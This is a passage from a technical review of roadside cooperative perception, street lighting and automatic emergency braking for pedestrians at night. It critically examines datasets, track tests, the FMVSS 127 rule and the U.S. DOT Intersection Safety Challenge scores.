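| Late fusion | Boxes | 0.11 MB | 0.7 s |

Without compression, intermediate fusion can produce messages larger than the raw data, though it is often described as a compromise between the other two. Most of the methods that Wu and colleagues tested send smaller messages, but all needed more than 100 milliseconds per frame. The method that sent the least data took 0.3 seconds to send 60 kilobytes from a roadside unit.

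They then recalculated the detection scores with these delays. One method with large messages scored 0.81 for cars when three partners shared data over an unlimited network, but 0.32 over the real radio. With the roadside unit as its only partner, it scored 0.43 because fewer senders shared the channel. The method that sent the least data, also with only the roadside unit, dropped from 0.58 to 0.57.

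Small messages do not eliminate radio loss. In a separate test, 38% of packets failed to arrive even though the data volume was below the radio's capacity, and this reduced accuracy. Wu and colleagues scored only cars, so the effect on pedestrian detection remains unknown. Most other recorded datasets contain no radio measurements, and their scores are calculated as if every message arrived.

Compression may make intermediate fusion practical. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) limited each sender to 2 kilobytes per message and reached an average precision of 0.48 for pedestrians on V2X-Real, an American dataset from 2024. The best method without a size limit in its comparison scored 0.57, but used a different detector.

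### CoInfra

The *CoInfra* project has installed 14 sensor nodes on light poles at the University of Waterloo in Canada, about 7.5 metres above the ground. Each node has a lidar, two cameras, a small computer and a 5G modem, and runs on solar power. The published dataset, from the eight nodes around a roundabout, contains 294,000 lidar frames and 589,000 images recorded in sun, rain, heavy snow and freezing rain.

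The nodes send their data over a commercial 5G network to a central server, which combines them. The size of the message largely determined the delay:

| Message from each node | Size | Average delay to the server | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 1–2 KB | 24 ms | None |
| Cropped lidar data | 30–40 KB | 44 ms | None |
| Two compressed camera images | 500–600 KB | 2.2 s | 64% |

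Weather hardly affected the network. For messages of 1 to 12 kilobytes, the average delay was 28 to 32 milliseconds in clear weather, rain and snow, and fewer than 1 in 200 took over 100 milliseconds. Freezing rain affected the sensors more, as ice blurred the camera images and blocked some of the lidar beams.

Each node takes about 52 milliseconds to process its data, and the server has combined the data from all nodes an average of 42 milliseconds later. If sending the message to the car takes another 30 milliseconds, the total is about 0.12 seconds, well under the 0.3 seconds assumed in the stopping-distance examples above. However, the project did not measure how long sending the message takes.

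Combining the nodes' raw data improved detection of pedestrians and cyclists far more than detection of vehicles. With lidar and cameras, average precision for pedestrians and cyclists was 0.62 when the detector used the combined data and 0.34 when each node detected objects separately. For cars and trucks, the scores were 0.995 and 0.91. A single node recorded an average of 11 lidar points on a person, compared with 20 for all nodes together. Snow reduced the combined score for pedestrians and cyclists from 0.65 to 0.59.

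The detector would probably score lower than this at a new site or even on a new day. The project assigned individual moments at random to training and testing, so the detector may have trained on scenes recorded a tenth of a second before the test scenes and almost identical to them.

### Critical-frame completeness

The project's best-known result concerns an automated shuttle that drove through the roundabout while the nodes recorded. For each moment, or frame, the researchers listed the road users relevant to the shuttle, such as people at the nearest crossing. They counted a pedestrian or cyclist as observable if at least 10 lidar points fell inside the labelled box, and a vehicle if at least 30 did. Critical-frame completeness is the share of frames in which every relevant road user was observable.

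This is a strict measure. If two people wait at a kerb and the shuttle's lidar can observe only one of them throughout, completeness is zero even though half the people are observable.

| Position of the shuttle | Relevant road users | Frames | Shuttle alone | With roadside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | Pedestrians and cyclists crossing | 156 | 100% | 100% |
| Entering | Pedestrians and cyclists waiting | 218 | 96% | 100% |
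| In the roundabout | Pedestrians and cyclists crossing | 236 | 76% | 99.6% |
| In the roundabout | Pedestrians and cyclists waiting | 185 | 33% | 86% |
| In the roundabout | Vehicles entering | 336 | 46% | 100% |
| Either | All pedestrians and cyclists within 30 m | 1,690 | 43% | 77% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 33–46% to 86–100%, combines the rows for waiting people and entering vehicles. For people on the crossing, who matter most for immediate braking, the shuttle alone already reached 76%. Roadside data added little while the shuttle was entering, because the shuttle already had a good view.

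The lowest figure comes from 185 frames, less than 20 seconds of recording at ten frames a second. All the shuttle runs took place in clear weather.

The measure also depends heavily on the threshold. A pedestrian with nine points counts as invisible, although Chandra Sekaran and colleagues include people with as few as five in their detection tests. A lower threshold would probably raise the shuttle's score. The count excludes the shuttle's camera data and anything its tracker would retain from earlier frames.

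This test measured only whether enough laser points landed on each person, without running a detector. For waiting pedestrians and cyclists, the shuttle's lidar alone reached the threshold in 45% of cases. The roadside lidars alone reached it in 65% of the remainder, for a total of 81%. The reported combined figure is 90%, so about 9 cases in every 100 reached the threshold only because the researchers combined the two sets of points. A network that sends finished detections, as *CoInfra* does in live operation, could miss many of those people.

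Despite these reservations, the result for crossing pedestrians and cyclists is good evidence that sensors on several poles cover areas hidden from a vehicle's sensors, but weaker evidence of how often a car's software would have missed someone.

### Pedestrian scores

Shenkut and Bhagavatula (2025), in *FocalComm*, note that researchers in this field have neglected pedestrians and often tune their systems for vehicles. The three datasets below allow a separate comparison for pedestrians. Scores are average precision, given first for the car's own sensors and then for the combined data.

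| Dataset | Partners | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mixed Signals*, one junction in Sydney | One roadside unit | 0.46 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.46 |
| V2X-Real, tested by Shenkut and Bhagavatula | Up to one car and two roadside units | 0.32 → 0.57 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| *UrbanIng-V2X*, a junction not used in training | One car and two poles | 0.02 → 0.07 | 0.49 → 0.53 |

The detectors and counting rules differ, so the rows are not a ranking of the three systems.

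*Mixed Signals* is the most direct test for a city, because the roadside unit is the car's only other source of data. Luo and colleagues also trained the roadside unit's detector separately and then left it unchanged, as it would be if someone else had installed the equipment. The row in the table is for late fusion and the car with an all-round lidar view. A small electric vehicle whose tilted lidar could not cover the area behind it gained more, from 0.08 to 0.43. But one intermediate fusion method lowered the all-round car's pedestrian score from 0.46 to 0.37, so adding roadside data can make detection worse if the software combines it badly. The test set covers only about two minutes at a single junction, and it includes people whom only the roadside unit could detect, whether or not they were near the car's path.

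In V2X-Real, the second car alone provided most of the improvement. With that car as the only partner, the pedestrian score was 0.54, and adding the roadside units raised it to 0.57. But a second connected car will rarely be nearby while few cars have the necessary radios.

Better onboard software can compete with cooperative methods, at least at detecting vehicles. In the original V2X-Real tests, the best cooperative method scored 0.63 for vehicles and 0.37 for pedestrians. Shenkut and Bhagavatula's newer detector scored 0.74 for vehicles without any outside data, but only 0.32 for pedestrians. This suggests that a second viewpoint is hardest to replace when detecting pedestrians.

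Pedestrian scores are low partly because of the scoring rule. In the table, a pedestrian detection counts as correct only if the overlap is at least 0.3. If a person's box is 0.6 metres wide and the detector places it d metres to one side, the overlap is (0.6 − d)/(0.6 + d). The detection fails once d exceeds 0.32 metres, or 0.2 metres under the common threshold of 0.5. A car could often brake correctly with an error of that size, but the detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers the combined pedestrian score in V2X-Real from 0.57 to 0.27.

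Scoring rules can change the measured benefit of cooperation. When Zhao and colleagues merged all V2X-Real classes into one and scored a smaller area, cooperation raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. In published results under the official rules, it raised the score from 0.21 to 0.36. The models also differed, so the rules explain only part of the difference between these gains.

They also asked whether a roadside unit helps most when no other connected car is near, as would usually be the case today. In one set of recordings, the gain from the unit was 17 times as large in those frames as in others. In a broader set, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 7.6, depending on the model, the scenes and whether they compared absolute or relative gains. It is plausible that the unit helps more when no other connected car is near, but how much more is unsettled.

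### Unfamiliar junctions and shifted sensors

A detector can learn the layout of the junctions it was trained on. On *UrbanIng-V2X*, one cooperative method scored 0.22 for pedestrians when tested at familiar junctions. When Chandra Sekaran and colleagues left each junction out of training in turn and tested on it, the score fell to between 0.06 and 0.11. The vehicle score fell proportionally less, from 0.75 to between 0.45 and 0.65.

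Cities could train a detector for each site, but they would have to label data there. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (Shang and Li, 2026) used 8,000 hand-labelled frames from one New York junction, or about 13 minutes of lidar data. The resulting roadside detector scored 0.60 for pedestrians and 0.90 for cars at the same junction.

Sensors can also move after installation. If a pole twists by half a degree, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears 0.35 metres from their true position, which is enough to fail the more lenient overlap test above. At one degree the error is 0.7 metres.

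Recorded datasets give little idea of how often this happens, because their makers correct the alignment before publication. Wu and colleagues, for example, searched each car's whole recording for the frame that best matched the roadside lidar, then used it to correct the others. A live system cannot do this because it has not yet recorded the later frames. Zhao and colleagues added position errors to simulated cars and found that accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.82 as the typical error grew to one metre. They kept the position of the roadside unit exact throughout, so they did not test the effect of a shifted pole.

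### Whether the car would have braked

In a recording, the car's path and speed are fixed. Adding roadside data may let a detector find a hidden pedestrian, but the car cannot slow down in response, and the pedestrian cannot react to a slower car. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) noted that earlier studies had not tested such systems in live operation, which is the only way to observe these reactions on a real street.

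Researchers could still use recorded data to answer the narrower question of how much earlier the roadside sensor detects each person than the car does, which matters for braking. At 40 km/h, the car in the earlier example needed the roadside sensor to detect the man half a second before its own sensors did. Average precision and critical-frame completeness don't measure this lead, so a sensor that detects someone two seconds early can score about the same as one that detects them a tenth of a second early. *UrbanIng-V2X* and *Mixed Signals* both give each person an identity that lasts from frame to frame, so researchers could calculate the lead from existing recordings.

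## Controlled tests of street lighting and automatic braking at night

On a test track, researchers can observe whether a car brakes, which they cannot learn from recorded data. They drive the car towards a dummy at night, then repeat the run with different lighting or different clothes on the dummy. Several American groups have done this with ordinary cars.

### How light makes a person visible to a camera

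Lux measures the light falling on a surface, or illuminance, but a camera records luminance, the light that the surface sends back towards it, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). For a matt surface, the two are related as follows:

luminance = reflectance × illuminance / π

At 20 lux, a black sweatshirt that reflects 5% of the light has a luminance of 0.3 cd/m², and a white one that reflects 80% has a luminance of 5.1 cd/m². More light also reduces image noise relative to the signal, roughly halving it when the light quadruples.

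The person must also differ from whatever is behind them. Bhagavathula, Gibbons and Nussbaum (2018), in *Does the interaction between vehicle headlamps and roadway lighting affect visibility?*, use the standard measure of contrast:

C = (Lt − Lb) / Lb

Here Lt is the luminance of the person and Lb is the luminance of the background. Contrast is positive when the person is brighter than the background and negative when the person is darker.

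If a lamp puts 20 lux on someone in the black sweatshirt, the contrast is +5.4 against an unlit road of 0.05 cd/m² and −0.7 against a well-lit street of 1 cd/m². A grey jacket that reflects 16% of the light would have almost exactly the same luminance as the well-lit street, making its wearer nearly invisible. The same lamp can therefore help a great deal at an isolated crossing but much less on a street that is already bright.

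Headlamps complicate this further because they add more light as the car approaches. Bhagavathula and colleagues photographed small grey targets at a junction in Virginia from 120 to 20 metres away. Under some lighting layouts, a target was at first darker than its background, became invisible as its contrast passed through zero, and then became brighter than its background as the headlamps reached it. Pedestrians are larger, and often parts of them were brighter than the background while other parts were darker, so a detector may pick up only part of a human outline.

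Glare from an oncoming headlamp or a badly shielded street lamp reduces contrast because the camera lens and windscreen scatter some of the light across the whole image. If the scattered light adds a uniform luminance V, contrast falls to (Lt − Lb) / (Lb + V). With V at 0.5 cd/m², the contrast of the person in black on the unlit road drops from +5.4 to +0.5.

The position of a street lamp determines which side of a pedestrian it lights. A lamp directly overhead lights the head, the shoulders and the asphalt, but puts almost no light on the rest of the body. A lamp beyond the crossing lights the person's far side and the road behind them, leaving a silhouette. A lamp before the crossing lights the side facing the approaching car.

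For a lamp 8.5 metres high that shines equally in all directions, the light on an upright surface 1.5 metres above the road is proportional to x / (x² + 7²)^1.5, where x is the lamp's horizontal distance from the person in metres. This is zero directly below the lamp and greatest at about 5 metres. At 3 metres it is 86% of the maximum.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) recommends 20 lux on a vertical surface at crossings, measured 1.5 metres above the road, from a lamp at least 3 metres before the crossing. Kidd and Spivey (2025) explain in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* that this placement is meant to give positive contrast. A two-way road needs a lamp for each direction.

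The 20 lux figure comes from research on human vision. The FHWA report *Street Lighting for Pedestrian Safety* (Terry, Gibbons and colleagues, 2020) kept it as the minimum for crossings, although in the report's experiment, light above about 9 lux gave drivers little extra help in spotting child-sized figures. Away from crossings, the report recommends 10 lux where more than 100 pedestrians pass per hour and 2 lux where fewer do.

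### Three cars at a lit crossing

Kidd and Spivey tested whether 20 lux also helps automatic braking. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. They drove 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing from either side of the road. All three braking systems use forward cameras, and two also have radar.

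The crossing had either no added light or an average of 10 or 20 lux. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The jacket and strips were retroreflective, meaning that they send light back towards its source, so they look bright to someone behind the headlamps.

The researchers used low beams throughout, and added a high-beam test with black clothing and no street lighting. They repeated each combination up to three times from each side, but stopped early once a car was clearly braking well or not at all. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction on low beams in each condition:

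| Car | Clothing | No added light | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | Black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| | White | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| | Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| | White | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| | Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| | Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | Black, white or jacket | 100% | 100% | 100% |
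| | Reflective strips | 100% | 82% | 100% |

In the high-beam test, the Honda lost 40% of its speed, the Mazda 68% and the Subaru all of it. A figure below 100% means the car hit the dummy at least once. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%.

The main evidence for lighting comes from the tests with the dummy in black. With 20 lux, the Honda slowed about as much as it did on high beams, and the Mazda slowed more. But 10 lux made almost no difference to either car. If that holds more widely, a city that provides half the recommended light may get much less than half the benefit.

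Reflective clothing made braking worse in several conditions. The Mazda did not brake at all for the dummy with reflective strips, even at 20 lux, where it had lost 84% of its speed for the same dummy in plain black. The Honda did not respond to the strips or the jacket at any light level, so on a lit crossing it did better when the dummy wore plain black. With the jacket, the Mazda braked better on a dark or dimly lit crossing but worse at 20 lux. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cameras may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human form.

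The 167 runs cover 39 combinations of car, light and clothing, or about four runs each, so a single run without braking can lower an average by some 25 points. The Honda's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothing as the light increased may be the result of one such run. The crossing was also the only lit part of the road, which favours positive contrast, whereas a crossing on a busy street has shop windows and other lamps behind it.

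The differences between the cars were larger than any effect of lighting. IIHS had rated the CR-V's braking at night "advanced", its second-highest rating, in a test whose dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. A system that does well with one outfit can evidently fail with others.

### Light level, road surface and speed

An earlier test varied the lighting more finely but used only one car. For the National Academies' *Gaps and Emerging Technologies in the Application of Solid-State Roadway Lighting* (2024), researchers drove a 2019 Subaru Outback, whose automatic braking system uses two cameras, towards a stationary dummy on a Virginia test road. They compared LED lamps of three colours at three brightness levels with an unlit road, and lit the dummy at either 2 or 20 lux.

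The reported results are changes in the odds that the car would brake. Odds can make an effect sound larger or smaller than it is, so the last column converts them to numbers of runs out of 100, assuming the car brakes in 90 under the better condition.

| Worse condition | Better condition | Change in odds of braking | Runs with braking, down from 90 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lux on the dummy | 20 lux | −14% | 89 |
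| Wet road | Dry road | −28% | 87 |
| Dummy side-on to the car | Facing the car | −64% | 76 |
| Asphalt | Concrete | −72% | 72 |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 20 mph (32 km/h) | −90% | 47 |

Of the factors in the table, speed had by far the largest effect and light on the dummy the smallest. More light usually also made the car brake from farther away, which matters even when it would have braked with less light. However, two of the nine combinations of lamp colour and brightness gave lower odds of braking than no street lighting.

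The National Academies recommend 20 lux on pedestrians for automatic braking. The test supports this only loosely, because it compared 20 lux with 2 lux and no level in between. Lamp colour had no major effect, which suggests that cities can choose it on other grounds. The lower odds on asphalt are harder to address through design, and the report advises more light on dark surfaces.

### How much speed darkness costs

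In *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed a much larger set of IIHS tests, with 5,894 valid runs by 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. They calculated a "brake threat number", which compares the braking a car needs to avoid the dummy with the hardest braking available. A value below 1 means the car can still stop in time.

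By day, the average system could avoid the dummy at closing speeds below 67 km/h. At night with high beams the limit was the same, but with low beams it fell to 49 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 25 metres to stop from 67 km/h and 13 metres from 49 km/h, so low beams reduced the braking distance available to the average system by nearly half.

The night-time limit is probably too high because Kidd and colleagues left out runs in which the car never braked, and such runs are likely to be more common in the dark. The Honda and the Mazda in the lighting test both hit the dummy repeatedly at 40 km/h, well under the average limit.

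The high-beam result is the clearest evidence that more light helps automatic braking, but it does not show that a street lamp would help as much. High beams light the person from the camera's direction and from far away, and they light distant backgrounds much less. A street lamp lights the person only near the crossing and also brightens the road.

### Newer cars on an unlit road

The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four car models at night in 2019 and found that none braked for a pedestrian. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the test with newer versions of the same models. Each car approached at 40 km/h on low beams, with no street lighting, while an adult-sized dummy in ordinary clothing moved across its path.

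| Model | Collisions avoided, 2019 test | Collisions avoided, 2025 test | Impact speeds in the other 2025 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | None |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 14 km/h |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 18, 40 and 40 km/h |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 11, 21, 35 and 39 km/h |

The total rose from none of 16 runs to 12 of 20, or 60%. This is real progress that did not come from street lighting. The 60% is an average across four quite different cars, not an estimate of how all new cars perform.

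The Tesla's result also depended on AAA's driver, who lifted off the accelerator within half a second of the car's warning in every run. AAA's recorded distances and times imply that the Tesla had already slowed to about 30 km/h when its automatic braking began, about 3 metres from the dummy. If the driver had ignored the warning, some of the four near misses might have been collisions.

In AAA's night tests, the Accord stopped 1.1 metres short of the dummy when it began braking 0.77 seconds before the predicted collision, but hit it at 18 km/h when it began at 0.53 seconds. By day, it consistently began braking at about 1 second and stopped at least 2.4 metres short. Street lighting that let the camera detect the dummy a quarter of a second earlier could have prevented the 18 km/h collision, but AAA did not test the cars under street lights.

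### Crash records

In a 2022 IIHS study, Jessica Cicchino found that cars with pedestrian braking had a 27% lower rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes of all severities on public roads than cars without it. She found fewer crashes in daylight and in the dark under artificial light, but no benefit in the dark on unlit roads.

This pattern would be expected if cameras need street lighting, and it comes from real pedestrians in their own clothes, but it does not show what lighting a particular road would achieve. Unlit roads tend to be faster than lit ones, and in the track tests higher speed impaired automatic braking at least as much as darkness did, so speed may explain some of the missing benefit. On a road where cars travel at 80 km/h, the average system in the IIHS tests would have braked too late even in daylight.

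The study covers older cars. Its finding of no benefit on unlit roads agrees well with AAA's 2019 tests, in which four popular models failed every night-time run. Cars like the 2025 Camry may do better on the same roads, although stopping for a dummy at 40 km/h does not show that a car can do so at higher speeds.

### Who is most likely to be missed

Road workers and emergency crews may be at particular risk from automatic systems at night because of their protective clothing. AAA repeated its tests with the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective bands, the highest class of American safety clothing. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with this dummy, according to an AAA fact sheet (2025). At night, the Camry again avoided all five collisions. The Accord hit the dummy at full speed all five times without a warning, although it had avoided two collisions when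 the dummy wore ordinary clothes.

Kidd and Spivey had used strips on black clothing and thought that strips on a fluorescent background might interfere less with the cameras. The Accord's failure shows that fluorescent clothing does not solve the problem for every car. Brighter crossings may not solve it either, since the CR-V and the CX-5 failed with the strips at 20 lux as well as in the dark. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reports that AAA wants regulators to add night tests with high-visibility clothing.

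In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled people by apparent age and sex. The detectors were research software, not systems from cars on sale. On average, their miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps between women and men (1.2 points) and between darker and lighter skin (0.4 points) were small, but at night the detectors missed a significantly higher share of women than of men. The skin-tone comparison used only one of the four image collections because the European ones showed too few people with dark skin.

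The images included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so occlusion cannot explain the gap for children. Size may explain part of it, because a child 1.2 metres tall is only about two-thirds as tall in pixels as a tall adult at the same distance. A camera that estimates distance from the height of the box may also overestimate how far away a child is. If it assumes a body height of 1.83 metres, as in the formula given earlier, it will place that child at about 30 metres when she is 20 metres away.

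More light could narrow these gaps. In some of the brighter images, the detectors found more people and performed more equally across groups. But image brightness also depends on the camera's settings and the time of day, so this is only indirect evidence that street lamps would help.

A child may also receive less light than the lamp's design figure. Engineers measure the 20 lux 1.5 metres above the road, which is higher than most young children's heads. The idealized lamp described earlier, placed 3 metres before the crossing, would give about 15 lux at a child's chest, 0.75 metres above the road. The braking tests in this section all used adult-sized dummies, so they cannot show whether 15 lux is enough for a production car to detect a child.

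### Whether better cars will make better lighting unnecessary

The Forester stopped for the dummy on an unlit road, whatever clothing the dummy wore. Camera-based braking can therefore work well at 40 km/h without street lighting, and a car that can do this has been on sale since 2023. If every car performed this well, a city would have much less reason to light crossings to help automatic braking, though human drivers would still need the light.

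In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, covers new passenger cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that these vehicles must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h). NHTSA expected the standard to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year, including those in crashes between vehicles.

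NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set the deadline at 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes this as an extension, but the proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The agency says the technology has progressed less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking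 for data on false alarms that make cars brake unexpectedly.

Safety groups draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the original rule already gave carmakers more than five years and 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The share may now be higher, since IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But the CR-V and the CX-5 had automatic braking too. The standard matters because it would require these systems to work in the dark, and the NHTSA tests suggest that many current ones would fail.

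NHTSA (2025) had planned to add pedestrian braking tests to its new-car ratings from 2026 but has postponed them by one model year, so buyers will also wait longer for official comparisons.

Better headlamps are another alternative to street lamps. High beams brought the average car's braking back to its daytime level, but drivers cannot use them constantly because they dazzle other people. In October 2026, NHTSA announced a revision of its vehicle lighting rules, in which it will examine ways to reduce glare (*Trump's Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards*). Bomey (2026), in *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards*, describes glare as a growing complaint about powerful LED headlamps. Simply dimming headlamps could make automatic braking worse at night. Headlamps that direct light away from other drivers while keeping it on the road would avoid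 this problem.

Carmakers could also add thermal cameras or lidar, which need no street lighting. The National Academies suggest that designers of braking systems add infrared or radar to ordinary cameras, and recommend extra sensors for roads with speeds above 20 mph. They also note that lidar is expensive and that noise in its night-time data can be a problem. On a hot evening, a thermal camera can show little contrast between a pedestrian and the road, because asphalt can be nearly as warm as the person's clothing.

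Extra sensors do not guarantee good braking, since at least one of the two poor performers in the IIHS lighting test had radar as well as cameras, as did two of the three cars tested. Street lighting probably helps automated vehicles with lidar less than it helps ordinary cars, but none of these track tests included such a vehicle, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

New street lights immediately help cars whose automatic braking works poorly in the dark. Such cars will remain in traffic for a long time, even if new models improve quickly. Under the proposed deadline, a carmaker could still sell one in August 2031, and its owner might drive it until the mid-2040s.

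Street lamps also last long enough to serve several generations of cars. The National Academies therefore advise cities to install lamps that can accept a control system later. A connected vehicle could then signal a dimmed lamp to brighten as the vehicle approached. Dimming would save electricity on empty streets, but the lamp would have to brighten early enough for the car's camera to detect a pedestrian and for the car to stop.

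## Tests of roadside pedestrian detectors

A roadside sensor can give a car the extra half-second it needs only if its software detects the pedestrian, locates him accurately and predicts where he is going. The U.S. Department of Transportation (U.S. DOT) tested all three tasks in its Intersection Safety Challenge, a prize competition that ran from April 2023 to January 2025. According to U.S. DOT's *Challenge Summary*, the department received 120 design papers in the first stage and gave 15 teams $100,000 each. Thirteen of those teams entered the second stage, Stage 1B, and ten shared $4 million in prizes.

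### One junction and 1,318 recordings

All the data for Stage 1B came from a four-way junction with traffic signals at a federal research centre in McLean, Virginia. The site had eight video cameras, five thermal cameras, four radars and two lidars. Between October 2023 and March 2024, staff recorded 1,318 scenes of one to two minutes each, by day and night and in sun, rain and snow. In some scenes, large objects blocked the view of one or more sensors.

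Adults walked, cycled and rode scooters through the junction, and some used wheelchairs, pushed strollers or carried large boxes. For dangerous scenes, staff used motorised dummies of an adult, a cyclist and a child 1.15 metres tall. A belt pulled the dummies across the road on a sled. They wore heated vests so that the thermal cameras could detect them, as Goli, Townsend and colleagues (2026) explain in *Creating a Data Science Competition for Intersection Safety Systems*.

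The organisers planned to measure each road user's true position with satellite receivers, but the receivers gave inconsistent heights. Staff instead drew a three-dimensional box around each road user in the lidar data. Competitors could use the same lidars for detection, so the scoring may favour teams that did.

The teams received about 82% of the recordings without labels and only 41 with them. U.S. DOT withheld the labels for the test recordings and cut each of these recordings off before the moment of possible danger, so that nobody could see what happened next. Teams had 72 hours to submit a first set of answers and six weeks to submit a final one. Most scores rose only slightly between the two submissions, which suggests that the teams relied mainly on their software and did little labelling by hand.

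### Finding people

In the first task, the software had to draw a box around each road user and name its type, such as a child or an adult in a wheelchair. A team got half the credit if its software correctly identified a road user as a pedestrian or cyclist but named the wrong type.

U.S. DOT scored detectors by mean average precision, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter than the versions described earlier. If a detector finds every adult but always places a 0.6-metre-wide box 10 centimetres to one side, the overlap is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. That passes five of the ten thresholds, so the detector scores at most 0.5 even though it found everyone. The same error on a car two metres wide gives an overlap of 0.90 and passes nine thresholds.

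*Insights from the U.S. DOT Intersection Safety Challenge Stage 1B* (Scarano, Silverstein and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 0.14 to 0.79 for the 11 teams with valid entries, with a mean of 0.55. Its list of key findings gives the mean as 0.67, but its detailed results and U.S. DOT's later slides both give 0.55. Because the scoring was strict, a mean of 0.55 does not imply that the detectors missed 45% of road users. Nobody has published the miss rate, which would be more useful to a city than these scores.

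The scores may also be too high, because the written definition of a false alarm covers only boxes that overlap a real road user too little. It leaves out boxes that overlap nobody, which are the ones that would make a car brake for an empty road.

| Road user | Times in the data | Mean detection score | Mean path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 149 | 0.71 | 13.3 m |
| Adult on foot | 98 | 0.67 | 6.2 m |
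| Adult in a wheelchair | 30 | 0.52 | 1.4 m |
| Adult with a stroller, walker, box or similar | 50 | 0.48 | 2.4 m |
| Adult on a bicycle | 64 | 0.45 | 6.3 m |
| Adult on a scooter or skateboard | 30 | 0.45 | 3.1 m |
| Child | 48 | 0.29 | 2.5 m |

Children had by far the lowest detection score. Scarano and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of examples, but wheelchair users appeared less often and scored much higher. The scoring explains some of the gap, because the same position error lowers the score more for a small box. If the child's box is 0.45 metres wide, a 10-centimetre error passes only three thresholds. Even so, the difference between 0.67 and 0.29 is large, and Li, Chen and colleagues also found a higher miss rate for children in tests of onboard detectors.

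All the human volunteers were adults, so the result for children measures only how well the software found one small mannequin on a sled. Real children vary more in shape and movement, which could make them harder to find, but they would also look more like the people in the ordinary street images used to train a detector.

### Predicting their paths

The second task was to predict where each road user would go in the five seconds after the recording stopped. Teams were scored on the average distance between the predicted and true positions over those five seconds. The best four teams had errors of 2.21 to 3.81 metres. The mean for all 11 teams was 6.56 metres, and the worst team's error was 15.7 metres.

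A traffic lane is about three metres wide, so an error of two metres is the difference between a pedestrian waiting on the pavement and one in the path of a car. A car that relied on such predictions would brake for people who were standing still, or carry on towards people who were about to step out.

Errors are smaller in the first second or two. If a team's error grew steadily from zero and averaged 2.21 metres over the five seconds, it would have been about 1.3 metres after 1.5 seconds and 4.4 metres at the end. The averages also include vehicles, which move much farther in five seconds than people, so the best teams' average error for pedestrians was probably below 2.21 metres. A working system could also correct its predictions with new sensor data many times a second, which the teams could not do once the recording had stopped.

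A program that assumes everyone will stand still has an average error of 2.5 seconds multiplied by the person's speed. For the adult dummies, which moved at 2 or 5 mph, that is 2.2 or 5.6 metres, while the teams' mean error was 6.2 metres. For the child dummy, which moved at 2 or 3 mph, it is 2.2 or 3.4 metres, and the teams' mean was 2.5 metres. A few very bad entries raised the teams' means, but the typical entry still seems to have done little better than this program.

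The low errors for children and wheelchair users are doubtful for another reason. The published formula multiplies each error by one if the team named the right type of road user and by zero if it named the wrong one. If U.S. DOT applied the formula as printed, a team's error was zero for any road user it misidentified. That would help explain why the groups with low detection scores tend to have small path errors, although slow movement also explains part of it.

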